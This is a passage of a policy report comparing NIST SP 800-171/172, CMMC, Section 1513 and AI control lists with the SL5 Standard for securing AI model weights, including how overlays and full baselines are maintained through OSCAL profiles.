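SP 800-171 has no legal force by itself. Federal agencies write it into their contracts, and other organisations can use it voluntarily. The requirements apply only to components that process, store or transmit CUI, or that protect those components. A contractor can therefore keep its CUI on an isolated part of its network and leave the rest out of scope, much as the SL5 Standard concentrates its strictest rules on Weight Enclaves.

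### What NIST cut

Ross and Pillitteri start from NIST's moderate baseline, because they assume that a leak of CUI would do at least moderate harm. They then decide whether to keep each of its 287 controls and enhancements:

| Decision | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 156 | AC-6, Least Privilege |
| Cut, because it is not directly related to confidentiality | 98 | CP-7, Alternate Processing Site |
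| Cut, because it is mainly the federal government's job | 22 | IA-2(12), Acceptance of PIV Credentials (federal identity cards) |
| Cut, because other controls achieve the same result | 11 | CM-11, User-Installed Software |

SP 800-171 is therefore the result of tailoring, like an overlay. It removes 131 entries from the baseline and adds none. NIST then merges the remaining 156 into 97 requirements.

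Many of the cuts are easy to defend, since emergency lighting does little to keep a document secret, but others are more doubtful. Ross and Pillitteri cut SI-7, which covers unauthorised changes to software, as unrelated to confidentiality, even though altered software on a weight server could leak the weights. They cut intrusion alarms (PE-6(1)), access agreements (PS-6) and independent assessors (CA-2(1)) for the same reason, though all three can help prevent a leak.

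A comparison with the SL5 Standard shows the effect on weight protection more clearly. Fifteen of its 43 entries are also in the moderate baseline. SP 800-171 keeps nine of them, including SC-7 (Boundary Protection) and CM-7(5) (Authorized Software), and drops six. Four of the six concern suppliers and products (SA-4, SA-11, SR-10 and SR-11). A developer that used only SP 800-171 would not be required to inspect its accelerators for tampering or check that components are genuine. It would also lack controls outside the moderate baseline, such as AC-3(2) (Dual Authorization) and SC-7(10) (Prevent Exfiltration).

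### New numbers and new wording

Each requirement has a three-part number that identifies the chapter, the family and the requirement. For example, Cryptographic Protection is 03.13.11. Ross and Pillitteri list its source, SC-13, under the requirement.

Most of the other numbers are just as hard to guess from the catalogue, partly because NIST merged so many controls. It combined the policy controls of 17 families, such as AC-1 and SC-1, into one requirement, 03.15.01. Requirement 03.13.08 merges five entries on protecting information in transmission and storage, including SC-8(1) and SC-28(1).

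Some controls also changed family. NIST left out the contingency planning family because it concerns availability, but kept two of its entries on backups, CP-9 and CP-9(8). They are now in the media protection family as 03.08.09. A reader who finds no contingency planning family could wrongly conclude that SP 800-171 has no rule on backups.

Merging can also remove a parameter. SP 800-171 requirement 03.01.01, Account Management, combines AC-2 with three of its enhancements. One of these, AC-2(13), covers disabling the accounts of high-risk people and has a parameter for the deadline, which CNSS sets at 30 minutes. Under the merged requirement, the organisation must still disable the account, but there is no deadline parameter. An agency that wanted the 30-minute limit would have to add it to the contract.

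Where a requirement has a blank, the federal agency can fill it. If neither the agency nor a group of agencies does, the contractor chooses the value. Each requirement also has a discussion, as in the catalogue.

### Why NIST supplied an overlay as well

Earlier revisions of SP 800-171 stated the requirements in short, general terms. According to NIST (2024), some organisations liked this, but others found the wording too open to interpretation, and assessors disagreed about whether an organisation had met a requirement. Many organisations also complained that they had too many security frameworks to follow. NIST therefore rewrote the list in the language of SP 800-53.

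NIST published a spreadsheet with Revision 3 of SP 800-171, called the CUI overlay, that traces the requirements back to the moderate baseline. An appendix to the list records which controls and enhancements NIST kept. The spreadsheet also covers control items, the separate parts of a control's statement, because NIST often kept only some parts of a control. A contractor that already runs a federal system can use the spreadsheet to find which of its existing records also count towards SP 800-171.

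The same tailoring decisions therefore exist in two forms. A small manufacturer can work from the 97 requirements, and an organisation that already uses SP 800-53 can work from the overlay.

Revision 3 also abolished a category of controls that earlier revisions had left out because NIST expected non-federal organisations to have them in place without being told. Feedback had shown that some organisations had not implemented even basic ones, such as written security policies, and that assessors did not check them. NIST reassigned the controls to other categories. The outline for NIST's AI overlays relies on a similar assumption, that an organisation has already implemented the whole moderate baseline.

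### Extra requirements for stronger attackers

Agencies can add requirements from SP 800-172 for CUI linked to a critical programme or high-value asset, because SP 800-171 is not meant to stop the most capable attackers. NIST designed SP 800-172 to counter advanced persistent threats. The current edition is *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026).

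SP 800-172 has three aims: to make systems hard to penetrate, to limit the damage if an attacker gets in, and to keep systems working during an attack. NIST identifies which of these aims each requirement serves and what effect the requirement should have on the attacker. This information would help an assessor judge an alternative measure, but the SL5 Standard doesn't give it for each entry.

Pillitteri and Ross do not expect agencies to select every requirement in SP 800-172. Each agency chooses according to its mission and risk assessment, so two contractors that both follow the document may have quite different protection. The document also depends on SP 800-171, which it supplements. Although NIST publishes SP 800-172 as a list, it works much like an overlay whose users choose which additions to apply.

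Revision 3, published in May 2026, replaced the original edition of February 2021. It added 80 requirements, withdrew 12 and significantly changed another 12, according to Mondaq's *Contractors Should Prepare As NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*. Much of the new material concerns acquisition and supply chains, where SP 800-171 drops several controls that the SL5 Standard uses.

### CMMC and the mismatch between editions

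The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Defense Department's programme for checking that contractors protect CUI. Level 2 uses the requirements of SP 800-171. Level 3 adds 24 requirements from SP 800-172 and a government assessment.

A restated list has to be updated whenever its source changes. NIST revised the moderate baseline in 2020, which made a new edition of SP 800-171 necessary, but it did not finish that edition, Revision 3, until May 2024. CMMC did not adopt Revision 3. Akin's *Surprise! GSA Releases New Cybersecurity Requirements* (2026) explains that the Defense Department let contractors continue to follow Revision 2 when Revision 3 came out.

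The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, published a guide in January 2026 that requires the newer Revision 3, according to Skadden's *New GSA Guide Imposes Strict Cybersecurity Obligations On Government Contractors* (2026).

| Programme | Edition of SP 800-171 | Requirements from SP 800-172 |
|---|---|---|
| CMMC Level 2 | Revision 2 (2020) | None |
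| CMMC Level 3 | Revision 2 (2020) | 24 from the 2021 edition |
| GSA's guide | Revision 3 (2024) | A selection from the draft of Revision 3 |

Revision 3 has 97 requirements, down from 110 in Revision 2, but Skadden notes that it is broader in scope. It adds three families, for planning, acquisition and supply chain risk. A contractor could pass a CMMC Level 2 assessment without the supply chain plan that GSA's guide would require for the same kind of information.

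NIST kept the old numbers and added zeros, so 3.1.1 became 03.01.01, but it also merged some requirements into others. A company that works for both agencies therefore cannot assume that evidence it filed under one number satisfies the nearly identical number in the other revision. DARPA, a research agency within the Defense Department, lists both revisions in its training material (DARPA, 2026).

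The government may eventually settle on Revision 3. Federal procurement officials proposed a rule in June 2026 that would require it for contractor systems that hold CUI, according to National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026). The rule would also cover commercial contracts, but not purchases of off-the-shelf products.

CMMC is under review. On 13 July 2026, the Defense Department paused Phase 2, which would have introduced third-party assessments on 10 November. A memo of 3 September told contracting officers to remove those assessments from solicitations and existing contracts, as MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports. Contractors still have to protect CUI and assess themselves. The department still uses Revision 2 for the assessments it carries out itself, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

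The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for information, and over half supported the pause. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, argued that compliance is only a check at one point in time and is not the same as security. According to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), the department's reform task force outlined short- and medium-term changes in late October. The pause was still in force when a House subcommittee held a hearing on 18 November.

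### What certification costs

When the Defense Department announced the pause, it cited Small Business Administration estimates that a small business would pay about $593,800 per certification if it needs a third-party assessment and about $388,600 if it is allowed to assess itself.

The second figure is about 65% of the first. If the two estimates cover similar firms, most of the cost comes from meeting and documenting the requirements rather than paying an outside assessor, and suspending third-party assessments would save a small firm only about a third of the total.

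Costs also vary widely between firms. At the November hearing, the head of a five-person company said it had received a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

Witnesses blamed part of the expense on unclear marking. If an agency marks a whole package of documents as CUI when only a few pages are sensitive, the contractor has to secure every system that handles the package. One witness said the department's task force had concluded that clearer marking could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs.

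An AI developer could control its costs the same way, because it decides which models and systems to protect. But a narrow scope can put model weights at risk. If the developer forgot to include a server that stores checkpoints, none of the requirements would apply to that server, and a thief could copy a nearly finished model from it.

### Section 1513

Congress has told the Defense Department to extend this system to AI. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. It requires the department to develop a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of AI systems it acquires, then change its procurement rules so that contractors have to follow it. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the text.

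The framework must cover insider threats, supply chains, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and data. Congress explicitly includes model weights, along with source code, training data and the methods used to develop a system. Under section 1513, only companies that develop, deploy, store or host these systems under an agreement with the department would have to comply.

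Congress requires the department, as far as feasible, to draw on existing documents, including NIST's 800 series, and to implement the framework as an extension of programmes such as CMMC. Any extra requirements for the most serious threats should suit all the department's software, though some parts can be specific to highly capable AI. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) takes its title from this link with CMMC.

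CMMC is an awkward foundation because it relies on SP 800-171, which protects only confidentiality, whereas section 1513 also covers tampering and poisoned data. To address those, the department would have to restore integrity controls such as SI-7 or take them from elsewhere.

The other difficulty is that Congress wants the strictest requirements, for the AI systems most attractive to highly capable attackers, to give protection similar to that of national security systems. CMMC Level 3 has 134 requirements, 110 from SP 800-171 and 24 from SP 800-172. If each combined about 1.6 catalogue entries, the average in Revision 3 of SP 800-171, they would correspond to roughly 215 entries. Impact Level 6, which includes CNSS's rules for national security systems, has 611 entries. This rough estimate suggests that a small AI supplement to CMMC would not be enough for the most attractive AI targets.

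The department must also weigh the security benefits against any resulting slowdown in AI development. This requirement could justify lighter rules for ordinary AI tools, but contractors could also use it to argue against expensive measures for the most capable models.

Congress set no deadline for the framework. It required only a progress update within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described section 1513 as a direction to develop requirements. It is unclear whether the department has finished the framework or delivered the update. The CMMC pause makes the task harder because the programme the department is supposed to extend may change.

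### RAND's list of AI controls

Other organisations have written AI-specific lists with their own numbering. RAND's AI security guide follows the life cycle of a system. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* covers the design phase and sorts 36 controls by whether they protect algorithms, computing equipment, data, or people. The guide is for AI systems in general and is separate from RAND's Security Levels.

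An identifier such as D.DSSAC-1 combines the asset (data), the subject (data storage security and access control) and a number. Controls specific to weights, such as MW.ACA-1, belong to later phases. In the design phase, the closest requirement for weight storage is D.DSSAC-1, which calls for encrypting stored data and controlling access to it.

The nearest control in SP 800-53 is SC-28, Protection of Information at Rest, with its enhancement SC-28(1) for encryption. RAND's version, D.DSSAC-1, is shorter and requires encryption directly. But SC-28 has a blank for the information to protect, which an overlay can fill with "model weights". D.DSSAC-1 has a fixed term, "stored data", so a developer has to work out that it includes checkpoints.

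RAND gives a practical reason for each control, which helps readers who are new to security. Its reason for COP.PIS-3, on discarded hardware, is that someone might recover model weights from equipment a company has thrown away or moved. A developer that read only the catalogue's general controls on cleaning storage media might not think to apply them to old accelerator servers.

The list is less suitable for a formal assessment. Almost none of the controls specifies a value; one exception requires a company to keep camera footage and access logs for 90 days. Some controls also repeat each other. COP.ACA-2 and HT.RBA-1 use identical words to restrict who may start or change model training, and D.ACA-1 and HT.PSAM-1 both restrict access to sensitive data by security clearance. An assessor who counted them separately would credit a developer twice for the same measure.

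RAND's table does not give matching SP 800-53 numbers, so a developer that already uses the catalogue has to map the controls itself.

### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a longer list called the AI Controls Matrix. Its requirements have codes such as DSP-17 (Sensitive Data Protection) and CEK-03 (Data Encryption).

Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* maps all 243 requirements to SP 800-53 and estimates how much of each the catalogue covers:

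| How much of a requirement SP 800-53 covers | Number of requirements | Share of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| At least 85% | 37 | 15% |
| From 65% to 84% | 161 | 66% |
| From 40% to 64% | 43 | 18% |
| Less than 40% | 2 | 1% |

The average is 74.4%, and no requirement is completely without a match. The percentages are expert judgements, so small differences between them mean little.

DSP-17 is the best comparison for weight storage. Open Security Architecture matches it to AC-3 (Access Enforcement), SC-8 (Transmission Confidentiality and Integrity) and SC-28. The table lists DSP-17 beside the corresponding requirements in the other two lists.

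| List | Requirement | Nearest controls for storage | Main difference from SP 800-53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-171, Revision 3 | 03.13.08 | SC-28 and SC-28(1) | Combines storage with transmission, and applies only to CUI |
| RAND's guide | D.DSSAC-1 | SC-28(1) and AC-3 | Requires encryption and access control together, without a blank for the information |
| AI Controls Matrix | DSP-17 | SC-28 and AC-3 | Applies to AI data, including weights |

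Open Security Architecture records a gap for DSP-17 because the matrix extends protection to weights, training data and embeddings (the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words or images). The gap is mainly in the catalogue's guidance, because weights are information that an organisation can already name in SC-28 and encrypt under SC-28(1). An overlay could close the gap with one parameter value.

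Other gaps are harder to close. Open Security Architecture finds that SP 800-53 does not address:

- tracing data from the training set through the model to its outputs
- privacy methods for machine learning, such as training on data that stays with its owners
- fairness, explainability and other aspects of responsible AI.

Most of these have little to do with weight theft. Data tracing is the most relevant, because it would help a developer identify which models had trained on a poisoned file.

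The mapping also records a lack of controls specific to AI interfaces, such as limits on how often a user may query a model. NIST's outline for its AI overlays partly addresses this gap by adding guidance to an existing enhancement, SC-7(10), to cover information that leaks through a model's answers. A gap in the mapping therefore does not always call for a new control.

The mapping has errors that make the AI-specific results less reliable. Open Security Architecture discusses red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, under AIS-13 (AI Sandboxing). It discusses synthetic data under DSP-21, which covers preventing and detecting data poisoning. It may have written some of these explanations for a different version of the matrix. The explanations for DSP-17 and CEK-03 fit their titles, so the comparison for weight storage is more reliable.

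The mapping starts from the matrix, so it can only identify topics that the matrix covers and SP 800-53 lacks. It cannot show, for example, whether the matrix has an equivalent of AC-3(2), Dual Authorization. A developer that wanted to replace its SP 800-53 controls with the matrix would need a mapping in the opposite direction to find out what protection it would lose.

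## Choosing between an overlay and a full baseline

NIST publishes its tailoring decisions for SP 800-171 both as a full list and as an overlay, so an organisation can choose either form. The choice affects how much its staff must read, which of its old records remain valid, and what it can write into a contract. There seem to be no published measurements of how long either form takes to adopt or audit, so this comparison rests on official guidance and the experience of organisations that maintain such documents.

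| Point | Overlay | Full list |
|---|---|---|
| Reading effort | Low for staff who know the baseline | High, but the same for everyone |
| Dependence on other documents | Needs the catalogue and usually a baseline | Can stand alone |
| Reuse of evidence | Easy, because control numbers stay the same | Needs a mapping if the list has its own numbers |
| Updates to SP 800-53 | Unchanged controls can follow the catalogue | The publisher has to copy each change |
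| Conflicts | The user has to settle them | The publisher settles them within the list |
| Contracts and audits | A contract must also name a baseline | A contract can name one document and edition |

### Reading effort and dependence

NIST's draft overlay for high-performance computing (HPC) saves reading for operators that already know the moderate baseline. They only have to read the 61 tailored entries, while a newcomer has to read all 288 and move between two documents.

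The SL5 Standard saves less because it reprints NIST's text for each of its 43 entries. A list of all 611 controls and enhancements in Impact Level 6 (IL6) would still be about 14 times as long at the same length per entry. But developers also need most of the IL6 entries, so the shorter document saves time only for developers who have already implemented them.

NIST's *OSCAL Control Layer*, a guide to writing baselines and overlays for software, compares them to "change lists or punch lists". A punch list is a builder's list of the jobs left on a nearly finished house, so it is useful to the people who built that house but would not help anyone build another.

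A full list can also depend on other documents. For example, the requirements in SP 800-172 only make sense alongside those in SP 800-171.

### Reusing evidence

An overlay keeps NIST's control numbers, so a developer can file old and new evidence together. For example, an SL5 assessor will look for the developer's existing test results on encryption during transmission under the same number, SC-8(1). With the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix, the developer would first have to work out that DSP-17 partly overlaps with SC-8(1).

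NIST's guidance supports reuse in at least one area, supply chain assessments. Its discussion of SR-5(2), which Thiergart and colleagues reprint, allows organisations to use evidence from one assessment in later ones and to share it where their agreements permit. A developer that X-rayed a batch of accelerators for one customer could therefore show the results to another.

A control with the same number may still need new evidence. SC-13, Cryptographic Protection, is in both FedRAMP High and the SL5 Standard. A certificate for a Level 1 cryptographic module might satisfy a FedRAMP assessor, but SL5 requires Level 3 for the encryptors between sites. The developer could reuse its key management procedures but would have to replace the encryptors.

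### Contracts and audits

SA-4, NIST's acquisition control, lets an organisation put security requirements in a contract "explicitly or by reference". Referring to a full list is simple. A customer can require SP 800-171, Revision 3, and both sides can look up the same 97 requirements. The reference has to name the revision because federal programmes currently use two.

A reference to an overlay has to answer more questions:

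- which version of the overlay applies
- which baseline lies underneath it
- which release of SP 800-53 supplies the text
- which document prevails in a conflict
- whether supplemental guidance is binding.

If a customer's contract requires only "compliance with the SL5 Standard, version 0.1", the supplier could implement all 43 entries and still have no tested plan for responding to an attack, because version 0.1 has no incident response controls.

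NIST's AI overlays are voluntary, so a contract that refers to them would also have to list the entries the customer wants.

An overlay lets auditors use NIST's assessment procedures for the catalogue's text. NIST (2025) updated the procedures and the catalogue together in Release 5.2.0. Auditors still have to devise new tests for the guidance an overlay adds, such as SL5's hardware cap on outbound data.

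### A developer that meets FedRAMP High

Consider a developer whose systems already meet FedRAMP High. It has at least 22 of the 43 SL5 entries: the 21 in NIST's high baseline, and SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration, which FedRAMP adds. To adopt the overlay, it would have to:

1. compare its parameter values and procedures for those 22 entries with SL5's, and change them where SL5 is stricter
2. implement the remaining entries, of which there are at most 21
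3. add whatever else the Task Force eventually requires from IL6, which has roughly 200 more controls and enhancements than FedRAMP High
4. have someone assess the changes.

The first step can be quick for some controls. Under PS-3, Personnel Screening, the developer could keep its background check procedure, shorten the interval between checks to 13 to 18 months, and add interviews for its most trusted staff.

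SC-7, Boundary Protection, is much harder. FedRAMP authorises cloud services, which customers reach through outside networks, whereas the SL5 Network has no external connections. The developer would have to move its covered models to a new network, and its FedRAMP evidence on the old network's firewalls and gateways would prove little about the new one.

Measures the two networks share, such as company policies, staff screening and supplier reviews, carry over best, but the developer still has to build the network.

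### A developer with only ISO 27001 or SOC 2

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certified company assesses its risks, chooses the security controls it needs and explains its choices, using the 2022 edition's list of 93 controls as a reference. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a company's controls against general criteria. The company writes its own description of the system and its controls.

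Both let a company choose how to protect its systems, so neither shows that the company has implemented any particular SP 800-53 baseline. A developer with only these certificates would still have to adopt the base requirements that SL5 adjusts, in addition to the overlay's 43 entries.

A full baseline that used NIST's high baseline as a minimum would start with 370 controls and enhancements and add the 22 SL5 entries that the high baseline lacks. The total would be 392, about nine times the number in the overlay. With IL6 as the minimum, the total would be more than 600.

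The table compares the work for four controls.

| Control | Developer with FedRAMP High | Developer with ISO 27001 or SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PS-3, Personnel Screening | Rescreen staff more often and add SL5's checks | Compare existing background checks with NIST's text, fill the gaps, then apply SL5's rules |
| SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration | Keep testing for exfiltration and add the hardware cap | Implement SC-7 first, then begin tests and add the cap |
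| AC-3(2), Dual Authorization | Add it to existing access controls | Implement AC-3 first, then add it |
| SI-4, System Monitoring | Extend existing monitoring to the new network | Implement it, although it isn't one of the 43 entries |

The developer cannot skip the baseline. If someone began copying weights, the cap would slow the theft, but the developer would need SI-4 to notice it and IR-4, on incident handling, to stop it. FedRAMP High already includes both controls. The developer with ISO 27001 may have similar measures, but it would have to show that they meet NIST's wording.

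A company certified to ISO 27001 usually has security policies, access reviews and records of staff checks to build on. NIST's mapping between SP 800-53 and ISO 27001 can help it find the matching records. A match shows only that two controls cover the same subject, so someone still has to check that the existing measure is strong enough.

The number of controls is a poor guide to the work involved for either developer. Writing a policy might take a week, while meeting SA-4 alone requires negotiating security features with a chip maker years before delivery. Securing buildings and chips could therefore take both developers more work than the rest of the baseline. The developer with only ISO 27001 would also have to set up several hundred ordinary controls at the same time.

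### What developers' certificates cover

Anthropic and OpenAI advertise SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certification for the services they sell to businesses, such as API access to their models. Those services need the weights of released models, so an audit may well have covered some of the servers that hold those weights. But an outsider can't tell from a service's name whether the audit also covered the cluster that trained the model, the storage for its checkpoints or the company's unreleased models.

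Unreleased models matter most for SL5, but a company could hold a valid certificate for its API even if the audit did not cover the cluster that holds its most valuable weights.

Customers and insurers can check whether the audit's scope includes every system that stores or can read a complete copy of the model weights, but they need to ask for more than the certificate. An ISO 27001 certificate has a scope statement, and the company must keep a record of which controls it applies and why. A SOC 2 report describes the system that the accountant examined, though companies usually share the full report only under a confidentiality agreement.

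Developers also publish accounts of their own security, such as Anthropic's announcement of its controls for Claude Opus 4. That announcement is more relevant to weight theft than a certificate for an API, but it is self-reported and doesn't list SP 800-53 controls that an outsider could check.

### How a new release reaches each form

Release 5.2.0 of SP 800-53 shows how updates reach overlays and full lists. An executive order on cybersecurity led NIST to revise its guidance on software updates and patches. NIST issued the draft changes on 22 July 2025, accepted comments for two weeks and published the final release on 27 August.

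Besides the three new entries, NIST reworded one enhancement, SI-7(12), and revised the discussions of six controls and enhancements. It also updated many lists of related controls. The table shows how four of these changes are handled in the SL5 Standard and SP 800-171, Revision 3.

| Change in Release 5.2.0 | SL5 Standard | SP 800-171, Revision 3 |
|---|---|---|
| New: SA-24, SA-15(13), SI-2(7) | No effect, because none is among the 43 entries | No effect, because NIST did not add them to the moderate baseline |
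| Reworded: SI-7(12) | No effect | No effect |
| New discussion: SA-4, Acquisition Process | The Task Force has to reprint it | No effect, because NIST left SA-4 out of the list |
| New discussion: SI-2, Flaw Remediation | Can reach developers through the underlying baseline | NIST has to edit the matching requirement |

SA-4 is the only one of the 43 SL5 entries whose text changed in the new release of the catalogue. Thiergart and colleagues' copy of the SA-4 discussion ends with a sentence about notice and timing for updates, which was the subject of that release. They probably copied the newer text, but their reference list cites the December 2020 edition, so a reader could be unsure which release SL5 follows.

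The HPC overlay avoids this problem by printing only its changes, so its users would find the new SA-4 discussion in the catalogue. But if a contract refers to "the current version" of SP 800-53, a supplier's obligations can change without renegotiation. Naming Release 5.2.0 instead keeps the obligations fixed, but they gradually go out of date.

FedRAMP handles this well on its 2026 web page by printing the catalogue's version number and the date of its last change beside each control. The SL5 Standard could do the same.

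An organisation has to read the list of changes in every release, because labels such as "minor release" don't reliably show what it can ignore. NIST (2023) defines a patch release as one with minor changes that do not affect technical content, but Release 5.1.1, which it calls a patch release, added a control.

When NIST issued Release 5.2.0, Pillitteri said that NIST could now develop and issue updates rapidly. This is good for the catalogue, but publishers of full lists may have to copy changes more often.

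Software can reduce that work. The Texas A&M System uses code to generate its control catalogue, which probably helped it adopt Release 5.2.0 within a week.

### Writing an overlay that software can read

NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is a set of machine-readable formats for catalogues, baselines and other security documents. In OSCAL, a baseline or an overlay is a profile, which is a file of references to controls together with instructions for changing them. According to NIST's *Creating a Profile*, a profile has three main parts:

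- import, which names a catalogue or another profile and selects controls from it
- merge, which arranges the controls and deals with duplicates
- modify, which sets parameters and adds or removes text.

The following profile is a simplified overlay for a weight store. It leaves out the merge section and some administrative details, and shortens the parameter names.

```yaml
profile:
  imports:
  - href: "#sp800-53-release-5.2.0"
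    include-controls:
    - with-ids: [sc-7.10, sc-7.21]
  modify:
    set-parameters:
    - param-id: sc-7.10-test-interval
      values: ["at least every six months"]
    - param-id: sc-7.21-components
      values: ["Weight Enclaves"]
    alters:
    - control-id: sc-7.10
      adds:
      - position: ending
        parts:
        - name: guidance
          prose: "Cap outbound data in hardware."
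```

The import part selects SC-7(10) and SC-7(21) from Release 5.2.0. The modify part fills in how often to test for exfiltration and which components to isolate, and adds a sentence of guidance to SC-7(10).

Software can turn this file into a new catalogue with the complete text of each selected control, a process called profile resolution. It fetches the original catalogue, copies the selected controls, fills in the blanks and inserts the new guidance. NIST's *OSCAL Profile Resolution*, which is still a draft, sets out the rules.

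The profile doesn't mention SC-7 itself, but the result would include it because, under the draft rules, selecting an enhancement also adds its base control unless the author turns this off. This prevents the mistake in the earlier five-control example, where one result included SC-7(10) without SC-7.

With resolution, a publisher can provide both a short document and a complete one by maintaining the short profile and using software to generate the full list. NIST already publishes resolved versions of its profiles alongside the originals. When the catalogue changes, the publisher can update the reference in the import part, run the software again and compare the new list with the old one.

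The Task Force could use the same method for SL5. After mapping SL5 to IL6, it could write a profile that imports the IL6 controls, adds the missing SL5 entries and applies SL5's values. The developer with FedRAMP High could then compare the result with its own profile, and the one with ISO 27001 could print the whole list. NIST also designed OSCAL to let a system security plan refer directly to the resulting set of controls, so an auditor could see exactly what the developer had agreed to implement.

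If the software can't fetch an imported catalogue while resolving a list, the draft rules require it to stop with an error, so a publisher should keep a copy of everything it imports.

### Conflicts that software cannot settle

Resolution gives the same result each time, but the rules that decide a conflict have nothing to do with which requirement is safer.

If two imports contain different versions of a control, the profile's author has two options. "Keep" leaves both versions in the list under the same number, which makes the list invalid. With "use-first", the software uses the first version it finds and discards the other. NIST has deprecated a third option that would have merged them.

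Although "use-first" keeps the first version of a control, parameters follow a different rule. If a profile sets the same parameter twice, the software applies the settings in order, so the second value replaces the first.

Combining values from two sources in one profile can weaken a control. For SC-10, Network Disconnect, CNSS allows at most 15 minutes of inactivity, while the US Education Department allows up to 12 hours on some networks. If an organisation put both values in one profile, whichever came last would apply. The 12-hour limit would give someone who found an unlocked computer 48 times as long to use its connection.

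SL5's version of IA-3 is ambiguous, and under the same rule the software would replace any broader list of devices with SL5's accelerators. To keep both, the Task Force would have to write a value that included both.

An exclusion removes a control only from its own import. If one import both includes and excludes AC-18, Wireless Access, the exclusion takes precedence, but AC-18 stays on the list if another import includes it.

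If an overlay sets a parameter for a control that the baseline lacks, then under the draft rules the software continues, possibly with only a warning. An organisation that ignored the warning could believe it had set a strict value for a control that was missing from its list.

A tool could automatically pick the shorter of two time limits, but many conflicts involve more than numbers. For CM-7(5), Authorized Software, the draft HPC overlay can allow users to run their own programs, while SL5 allows only tested and signed code to run in Weight Enclaves. If a profile included both, the software would print contradictory instructions, and someone who understands the cluster and its attackers would have to choose between them.

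### The Education Department's marked list

The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) System and Communications Protection (SC) Standard* (2025) combines a baseline and an overlay in one full list of controls for the SC family. It marks baseline controls with L, M or H for the impact levels at which they apply, and gives the department's own additions separate numbers under the heading "Control Overlay".

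| Entry | Mark | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| SC-7, Boundary Protection | L, M, H | Every system needs it |
| SC-7 ED-03 | Control Overlay (L, M, H) | The department adds rules on filtering, logging and encrypting connections |
| SC-8 ED-01 | Control Overlay (L) | The department extends SC-8 to low-impact systems, which the low baseline does not |
| SC-23(1) ED-01 | Control Overlay (M, H) | The department adds an enhancement that none of NIST's baselines includes |
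| SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration | None | It applies if an outside overlay or baseline, such as FedRAMP's, requires it |

A system owner can see on one page both what NIST requires and what the department has added. An appendix also lists the family's other controls, with a column for each baseline. It shows, for example, that SC-7(21) is in the high baseline and that SC-32 (System Partitioning) is in none.

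The unmarked controls are there because some of the department's systems must also follow FedRAMP's baselines, the tax authority's rules or an overlay for the government's most valuable systems. The department includes the controls from all three and sets their parameters in advance so that offices don't choose different values.

One of those values is the test frequency for SC-7(10), which FedRAMP, CNSS, NIST's AI outline and the SL5 Standard all leave blank. The department requires exfiltration tests at least twice a year. Its systems hold very different information from an AI developer's, but this shows that a standard can set a minimum interval without being tailored to each system. The Task Force could set one for Weight Enclaves.

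The hybrid has drawbacks. Systems under outside rules still have to follow the current versions of those rules, so the department's list doesn't replace them. If an outside rule became stricter, the department's value could be out of date until somebody noticed. A hurried reader might also think that every system needs the unmarked controls.

The department also has to keep its copy of NIST's text up to date. According to its revision history, it adopted the numbering format of Release 5.1.1 in February 2024, about three months after NIST's announcement. It last reviewed the SC standard in March 2025, before Release 5.2.0. That release changed little in the SC family, so the gap does no harm here, but the department would need to check its SA and SI standards more carefully.

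A marked list would suit the complete version of SL5, because the developers who need it will already have different controls in place. The Task Force could maintain the overlay as an OSCAL profile and use software to generate a list with every SL5 addition marked. The developer with FedRAMP High could then filter for the marked entries, while the developer with ISO 27001 could work through the whole list.
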